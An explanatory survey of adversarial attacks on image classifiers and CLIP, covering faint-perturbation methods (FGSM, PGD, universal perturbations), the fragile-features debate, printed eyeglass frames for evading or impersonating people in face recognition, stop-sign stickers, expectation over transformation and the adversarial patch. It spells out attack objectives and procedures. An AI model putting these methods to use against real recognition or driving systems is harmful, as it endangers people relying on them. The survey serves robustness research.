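# Adversarial patches, typographic attacks and the defences of image classifiers

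## How image classifiers and CLIP assign labels, and what an attacker may change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "banana" or "stop sign". An attacker can alter the picture, or the objects in front of the camera, so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person would still give the right one. The resulting picture is called an adversarial example.

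An attacker may add a printed sticker, a written word or a pattern too faint to see. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then placed an adversarial patch on the table, a printed sticker whose colours they had computed to change the label, and VGG16 answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. In an OpenAI photograph described by the news site The Decoder, an apple carries a handwritten note with the word "iPod", and OpenAI's model CLIP labels it an iPod. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows a panda that is labelled "gibbon" after an attacker adds a faint pattern to the image. The picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), where no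 number in the added pattern exceeds 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

These attacks work in different ways, so a defence against one may not stop the others. The faint pattern makes thousands of tiny changes that together alter the network's output. The sticker is a single region that influences the output more than the rest of the scene does. The note works because CLIP responds to a written word much as it responds to the thing the word names.

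### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through a long series of calculations with its weights, the numbers that training has set, and produces one score for each class. A classifier for ImageNet, the standard benchmark with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, produces 1,000 scores. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

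$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, and the sum runs over all classes. The label is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A class that leads another by 1 is 2.7 times as probable, and a class that leads by 5 is 148 times as probable. A fairly modest shift in the scores can therefore move nearly all the probability from one label to another.

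The probabilities also have to sum to one, so the classifier cannot assign a high probability to both a banana and a sticker next to it. Training treats only one label per image as true, even when the image contains several things, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. Brown and colleagues believe that their patch exploits this.

What an attacker most wants to know is the gradient. Take the score for "toaster" and ask, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the picture, how fast the score would rise if that number went up slightly. The list of answers is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x z$. For a small change $\delta$ to the picture $x$,

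$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + \nabla_x z \cdot \delta$$

so the attacker raises the numbers whose entry in the list is positive and lowers those whose entry is negative. Training relies on the same calculus but holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind nearly all neural network training, yields the whole list in one backward pass, which makes the attack cheap. The approximation is only good close to the original picture, and many attacks therefore take a small step, compute a new gradient and step again.

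### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood. Its weights are the same at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones, so a number deep in the network depends on a large part of the image. A ResNet, a widely used design, averages the final responses over all positions and computes the class scores from that average.

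*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has much less of this spatial structure built in. It cuts the image into squares, often of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 squares for an image of 224 by 224. The literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches, so "image tokens" is the safer name. The network multiplies the 768 numbers in each square by a learned matrix to get a vector, the image token, and adds a second learned vector that marks the square's position. It then puts the class token, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image, in front of the 196 image tokens. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

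Information gets from the image tokens to the class token through attention. An attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights thus record how much information moves from each part of the image to each other part. Several heads run side by side in each layer. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and the next has 24 layers of 16.

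*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) points out that the training signal comes only from the class token, so the architecture forces attention to spread information between that token and the image tokens. An attack confined to one region, such as a square in the corner of the picture, can therefore affect the class token directly in the first layer, while in a convolutional network its influence widens layer by layer.

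### CLIP and zero-shot classification

As described so far, these networks all choose from a list of classes fixed before training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on captions instead. CLIP has an image encoder, which is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and a text encoder, which is a transformer. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of the same length, called an embedding. The model measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

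Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained CLIP on them in batches of 32,768 pairs. CLIP compares every image in a batch with every text, which produces a table of about a billion similarities. Only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Each row is a classification problem in which CLIP has to pick the text that belongs to an image, and each column is the reverse problem. This method, called contrastive training, reduces the average error on both problems, which raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false pairs.

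CLIP's training objective doesn't specify which features of an image should be used to match it to its caption. If a photograph shows a shop whose sign repeats words from the caption, the model can use either the lettering or the building to make the match. This is probably part of why CLIP learned to read text in images, which Radford and colleagues list among the abilities it acquired in training.

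Zero-shot classification reuses the comparison. The user writes down class names and puts each into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The template brings the text closer to the captions in the training data, which are seldom single words. Fuller templates can also settle which sense of a word the user means: "boxer" is a dog in a set of pet photographs, but on its own it could as easily be an athlete. The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding $t_k$, the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $v$, and the probability of class $k$ is

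$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(v,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(v,t_j)}}$$

This is softmax again, with $s \cos(v,t_k)$ as the score. Training also sets the scale $s$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Robustness research still uses this rule. For example, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) defines CLIP's prediction as the class with the highest cosine similarity.

The following example uses invented similarities, two class names and a scale of 100.

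| Photograph | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "apple" | Probability of "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 0.27 | 0.21 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Apple with a note reading "iPod" | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

In the second row the scores are 25 and 29, and a lead of 4 gives "iPod" odds of about 55 to 1, or 98%. The similarity to "apple" has hardly fallen, so the embedding still reflects the fruit, and the 98% comes mostly from the scale. With $s = 1$ the same similarities would give "iPod" 51%. The result also depends on which names are in the list. If the user adds "an apple with a note saying iPod" and its similarity is 0.33, that name gets 98% and "iPod" drops below 2%, even though the photograph and the model are unchanged.

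Every step from the pixels to these probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker who has CLIP's weights can use gradients to compute faint patterns and patches, as with any other classifier. The attacker doesn't need gradients or weights to use the written note.

### What the attacker may change

Calling a classifier robust means little without saying what kind of attacker it is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks researchers to state a threat model for every defence, setting out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

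An attacker's capability depends mainly on the perturbation budget, which limits what they may change. One common budget allows a small change to every pixel. With a budget of 8/255, for example, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change. An $\ell_0$ bound limits how many pixels may change, but not how much each one changes. A patch budget lets the attacker change one region freely and nothing outside it. For example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of an image of 224 by 224. A handwritten note also fits a patch budget, but its content is restricted to legible words.

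Small budgets rest on the assumption that a slight change cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change of label must be the model's error. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model which fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The argument is reasonable, but a model that withstands changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel may still mislabel a picture containing a sticker, whose pixels can differ from the background by far more.

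A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of any defence in white-box access, which allows for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against a particular defence. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. Some black-box attackers can send it images and see the probabilities or just the label, then use many of these results to estimate which changes help. Others compute the attack on a substitute model of their own and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the target.

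NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. Carlini and colleagues still want defences tested against white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, because no one can count on keeping a defence secret. A defence that survives these attackers should also survive those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) notes that targeted attacks are often harder, so stopping untargeted attacks is a stronger result for a defence. Attackers may also compute a change for one image or look for a universal change that works on almost any image. A digital attack sets the values in the image file directly, while a printed one has to work across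 different distances, angles, lighting conditions and cameras.

The pictures described at the start differ on nearly all of these points:

| | Faint pattern on the panda | "Toaster" sticker | "iPod" note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Every pixel, very slightly | One region, freely | One region, legible text only |
| Access to the model | White-box | White-box, to five networks including VGG16 | None needed |
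| Goal | Any wrong label | "Toaster" | "iPod" |
| Images | This one | Any scene | Any object that can carry a note |
| Medium | Image file | Print | Handwriting |

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. A defence has to keep both high. A classifier that labelled every image "banana" would never change its label under attack, but it would mislabel every image of anything else.

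Robust accuracy should ideally measure how a model performs against the worst change within the attacker's budget, but researchers usually can't compute this exactly for a large network. Random tests are a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and it is an upper limit because a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every successful attack within the budget, gives a lower limit.

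Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker wanted, or any wrong label if the attack is untargeted. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack. Under attack, it labels only 200 correctly and labels 300 as "toaster", the attacker's chosen label. Clean accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy is 20%, and the targeted success rate is 30%. The untargeted success rate is 75%, because the model mislabels 600 of the 800 images it had labelled correctly.

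Papers calculate attack success rates over different sets of images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, reports that the evaluations it covers count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) tested written words on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the model mislabelled about a quarter of such images even without added text. They counted an attack as successful if the model ranked the attacker's class first with the text but not without it. Two success rates are comparable only if they are based on the same goal, budget and set of images.

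## 2013 to 2019: changes too small to see

In 2013 two groups, one in computer security and the other in image recognition, described attacks that use a classifier's own mathematics to make it misclassify inputs.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they had presented at a conference in 2013, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Their classifiers compute a score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker wants the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original input $x^0$:

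$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The algorithm takes a small step down the gradient of $g$, moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if the step took it outside, and repeats until the score stops falling. Biggio and colleagues used it to make a linear classifier label a handwritten "3" as a "7". They then tested it on PDF files carrying malware, where the attacker could only add keywords because removing content might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack was nearly as successful when the attacker could not see the model and trained a substitute on 100 files that the target had labelled. Neural networks were harder to fool because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient did not show which way to move the input. Adding a term that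 pulled the input towards known legitimate files largely solved this problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image networks fail on changes that people can hardly see. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

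An exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, balancing the size of the change against the network's error on the label $l$. The search succeeded for every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

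This was surprising because the same networks did well on photographs they had never seen, and researchers had assumed that a network that copes with new pictures would also cope with tiny variations on familiar ones. Results with random noise had not contradicted this. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks still classified about half the images correctly under noise so strong that people could barely read the digits. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which are so rare that a random draw never hits one, yet lie close to every point.

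### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed linearity as a simpler cause. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$, every change increases the score. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

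A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per input, the rise is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 15$$

If the other scores stay fixed, a rise of 15 makes the softmax odds more than three million times as high. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights all of size 0.01 the score would typically move by only about 0.04. This is why noise is such a poor test. The number of inputs matters just as much. In an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, the same weights and the same change would shift the score by 0.08. The argument depends on weights staying about the same size as the number of inputs grows.

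Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same trick to work with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the loss, a measure of the network's error on the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The method needs a single gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels between 0 and 1, it made one MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon = 0.1$ led to 87.15% errors.

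Two further results support the linear view. A logistic regression model, which has no hidden layers, went from 1.6% errors to 99% in telling 3s from 7s when the images were perturbed. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased $\epsilon$ for one image, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered like the rational numbers.

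### Projected gradient descent

One step along the gradient is a crude attack on a curved function. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that returns a picture to the allowed set. With a budget of 8/255, the attack might run as follows:

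1. Change every colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to step 2, for example ten times, and then try again from other random starting points.

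A colour value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105 and then 107. The next step would reach 109, so the projection sets it to 108. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at images about as far apart as random points in the budget, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. PGD became a common way to test models, and it is also used to generate the images for adversarial training.

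The same experiments showed a limit of the linear explanation. Some successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, and larger changes matched that gradient less closely. Linearity explains why a single step so often works, but attackers can also exploit the network's curvature.

### Changes that work on other models and other images

To test whether their attack depended on the quirks of one network, Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They computed changes against one network and amplified them to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network of a different size trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the altered images, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same strength caused less than 3% errors. Without the amplification, the network trained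 on the other half misclassified only 5.9%, so the result depends heavily on the size of the changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar weights from similar data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, gave the same wrong label as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. That is still well above chance for ten digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not attribute all transfer to linearity.

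*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can change the labels of most images. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern $v$ and goes through a set of training images. Whenever $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would take that image across the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and projects $v$ back into the budget. It repeats the pass through the set until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

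They used 10,000 images to compute each pattern and tested it on 50,000 others. No colour value changed by more than 10 out of 255. The fooling rate below is the share of test images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
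| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

The attacker needs a network to compute the pattern, but can then use it without knowing the target's weights or anything about the picture. A pattern computed from only 500 training images, one for every two ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Most of the altered images ended up in a few dominant classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect take up large regions of the space of possible images.

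### Real but fragile features

Linearity describes how small changes add up, but it does little to explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these patterns do help to predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that improves it, even one a person would not notice.

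They define a feature as a function $f$ that computes a number from an image. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

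A fragile feature, which the paper calls "non-robust", helps predict the correct label in unaltered images but stops being reliable when an attacker alters them. For example, a faint texture that is more common in cat photographs than in dog photographs would be fragile if an attacker could reverse it within the budget.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and assigned each training image a target label. In one version, they chose the target at random, so it occasionally matched the true label; in the other, they gave all images of a class the same new label. They then made a small adversarial change to each image so that the classifier gave the target label, and stored the image under that label. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered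 photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. The last row is the most informative. If the rule turns "cat" into "dog", all the cats in the collection carry the label "dog", so a network that learned their visible shape would mislabel real cats. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something useful from the adversarial changes.

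The theory also explains transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the collection with fixed relabelling. Attacks computed for the original network worked most often on the designs that learned most from that collection.

### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the adversarial changes had also introduced faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled collection, so part of the 63.3% may come from those traces. After training on the collection with fixed relabelling, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the objection does not weaken the 43.7% result.

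Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Wallace then trained a second network on only the 18,768 images that the first had got wrong, keeping the wrong labels, and it reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the mistake shows that the network associates green with frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the wrong labels pass on features, as their theory predicts.

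In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no such features. The attack pushes one network towards the target label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct one. It fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of these examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with a budget of 8/255. Networks trained on PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on normal photographs, and those trained on the new examples reached 2.5%.

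Nakkiran's result also counts against Wallace's explanation, because a trained network agreed with the labels in both collections, but a new network learned something useful from only one of them. The result shows that some adversarial examples are defects of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed fragile features were the only cause. Examples that transfer between networks matter more to an attacker without access to the target.

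### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds are. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and counted an adversarial example as a bug if its change hardly shifted the copies' answers. On CIFAR-10, weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly manipulated features that the copies shared. The two kinds also behaved differently under ordinary crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts. PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label.

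In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to hold only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that fragile features remained in the supposedly robust images, so filtering the data in this way is no substitute for adversarial training.

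*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelled-image experiment on five medical datasets and concludes that fragile features are widespread there too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust models beat standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to fragile features. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are useful in the way natural ones are, because they lose their value when a network is trained without labelled examples.

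*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, based on how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects on a target feature add up, much as the weighted inputs do in the linear argument.

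In small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training discards fragile features because they interfere with others and raise the loss under attack. In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, and the results suggested that the more robust versions had less of it. They had no way to vary superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network harder to attack.

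## 2016 to 2026: printed attacks and the adversarial patch

The faint patterns described above work when the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker trying to fool a camera can change only the scene in front of it, and the printer, light, viewing angle and camera all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the classifier.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed the pages with a phone, and some of the photographs still fooled a classifier. However, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the phone faced the page almost squarely. Attacks on people, objects and road signs have to work from many more positions.

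### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked neural networks that identify people in photographs, with one class per person. When they could change every pixel of the face in the image file, all attempts succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so a pattern this faint would be lost in print.

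They therefore moved the attack to a pair of glasses, whose frames could take much stronger colours. The frames covered about 6.5% of a face image of 224 by 224 pixels. For each attacker, Sharif and colleagues computed one pattern $r$ that worked across a set $X$ of photographs. At every step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would tolerate small movements. To impersonate a person $c$, the attacker minimises

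$$\sum_{x \in X} J(x+r,\, c) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

where $J$ is the network's loss on the label $c$, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of two penalties. The first penalty is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

It favours smooth areas of colour, because cameras blur sharp jumps between adjacent pixels. The second penalty, the non-printability score, discourages colours that the printer cannot produce. For one pixel with colour $\hat{p}$ it is

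$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

where $P$ is a set of 30 colours that represent the printer's range. The product is close to zero if the pixel is near any one of these colours, and large if it is far from all of them. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition raises the loss on their own name instead.

Sharif and colleagues printed the frames on photo paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them onto real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of a camera. The team tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In the last column, an impersonation counted only if the network reached a minimum confidence.

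| Wearer | People the network knows | Avoided recognition | Passed as the target | Passed as the target, with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonation, as expected for an untargeted attack. Success at impersonation varied widely with the target, and a confidence threshold stopped some attempts altogether. Against the smaller network, wearer C could not avoid recognition with normal-sized frames and needed frames covering 10% of the image. He was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

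The wearers stood at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows. These conditions are more like those at a door with a face scanner than those on a street. The attacks in the table were also white-box, although Sharif and colleagues report that they used a related method to impersonate people on a commercial system whose internals they did not know.

### Expectation over transformation

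A car approaches a road sign from changing distances and angles, so an attack on the sign must tolerate changes of more than a few pixels. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on stop signs. Brown and colleagues describe these attacks as either printing a large poster that looks like a stop sign or putting stickers on a sign. With black and white stickers alone, a classifier gave the attacker's label in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

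Other researchers doubted that such attacks threatened cameras in real use. Athalye and colleagues cite two studies, from 2016 and 2017, in which standard adversarial images stopped working after minor changes in viewpoint or lighting. Athalye and colleagues responded with expectation over transformation, a general method that includes these changes when calculating the adversarial image.

Let $T$ be a collection of random transformations, such as rotating the image, resizing it, darkening it or adding camera noise. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that receives the target label $\hat{y}$ on average over all of them:

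$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, \| \text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x)) \|_2 \Big]$$

The second term keeps the change inconspicuous. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences that people see, and $\lambda$ sets how much those differences count. The algorithm cannot compute the average over every possible transformation, so it draws a new random sample at each step. It applies each sampled transformation to the current image, computes the gradient of the objective through that transformation, averages the gradients and updates the image.

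The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly at some angles. In an invented example, one pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% at one angle and 1% at nine others, so its average log-probability is about −4.1. A second pattern gives the label 60% at all ten angles and averages about −0.5. The algorithm selects the second pattern, which is far more useful to an attacker who cannot control the camera's position.

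The same method works for solid objects. The attacker changes the object's texture, meaning the colours on its surface, and the transformation renders the object in a random pose. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering can be written as $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the texture. The gradient passes through this formula back to the texture. The program must recompute $M$ and $b$ for every new pose.

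Athalye and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, with target labels chosen at random. The success rate is the share of views to which the classifier assigned the target label.

| Test | Views per example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered photographs | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% |
| 200 textures on 10 simulated objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% |
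| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

The classifier labelled the printed turtle correctly in only 2 of the 100 photographs, and the baseball in 10. Prints of the same objects without the altered texture received the correct label every time. The more transformations an attack has to withstand, the larger the change generally has to be, and solid objects needed larger changes than flat images did. Athalye and colleagues thus answered the objection about viewpoint with expectation over transformation, but they had the classifier's weights, so their result did not show whether the attack would work on an unknown system.

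### The adversarial patch

The turtle's adversarial texture works only on that turtle. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that an attacker could print without knowing what else would be in the picture, so they dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see.

The calculation starts with an operation that pastes a patch into an image. Brown and colleagues write it with a mask $m$, which is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. For a patch $p$, an image $x$ and a transformation $t$ that sets the patch's size, angle and place, the result is

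$$A(p, x, t) = t(m \odot p) + t(1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first term supplies the pixels under the sticker, and the second keeps the original pixels everywhere else. The mask allows a patch of any shape, such as a circle.

The attacker then looks for the patch that makes the target label $\hat{y}$ most probable on average:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, t))\big]$$

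The average runs over a set of training images $x$ and over random transformations $t$, which include changes to the patch's position, size and angle. This is expectation over transformation with an added average over images. At each step the program applies random transformations to the current patch, pastes it into a variety of photographs and adjusts its colours to raise the probability of "toaster" across them. A pattern that depends on a particular background scores poorly on this average, so the resulting patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen.

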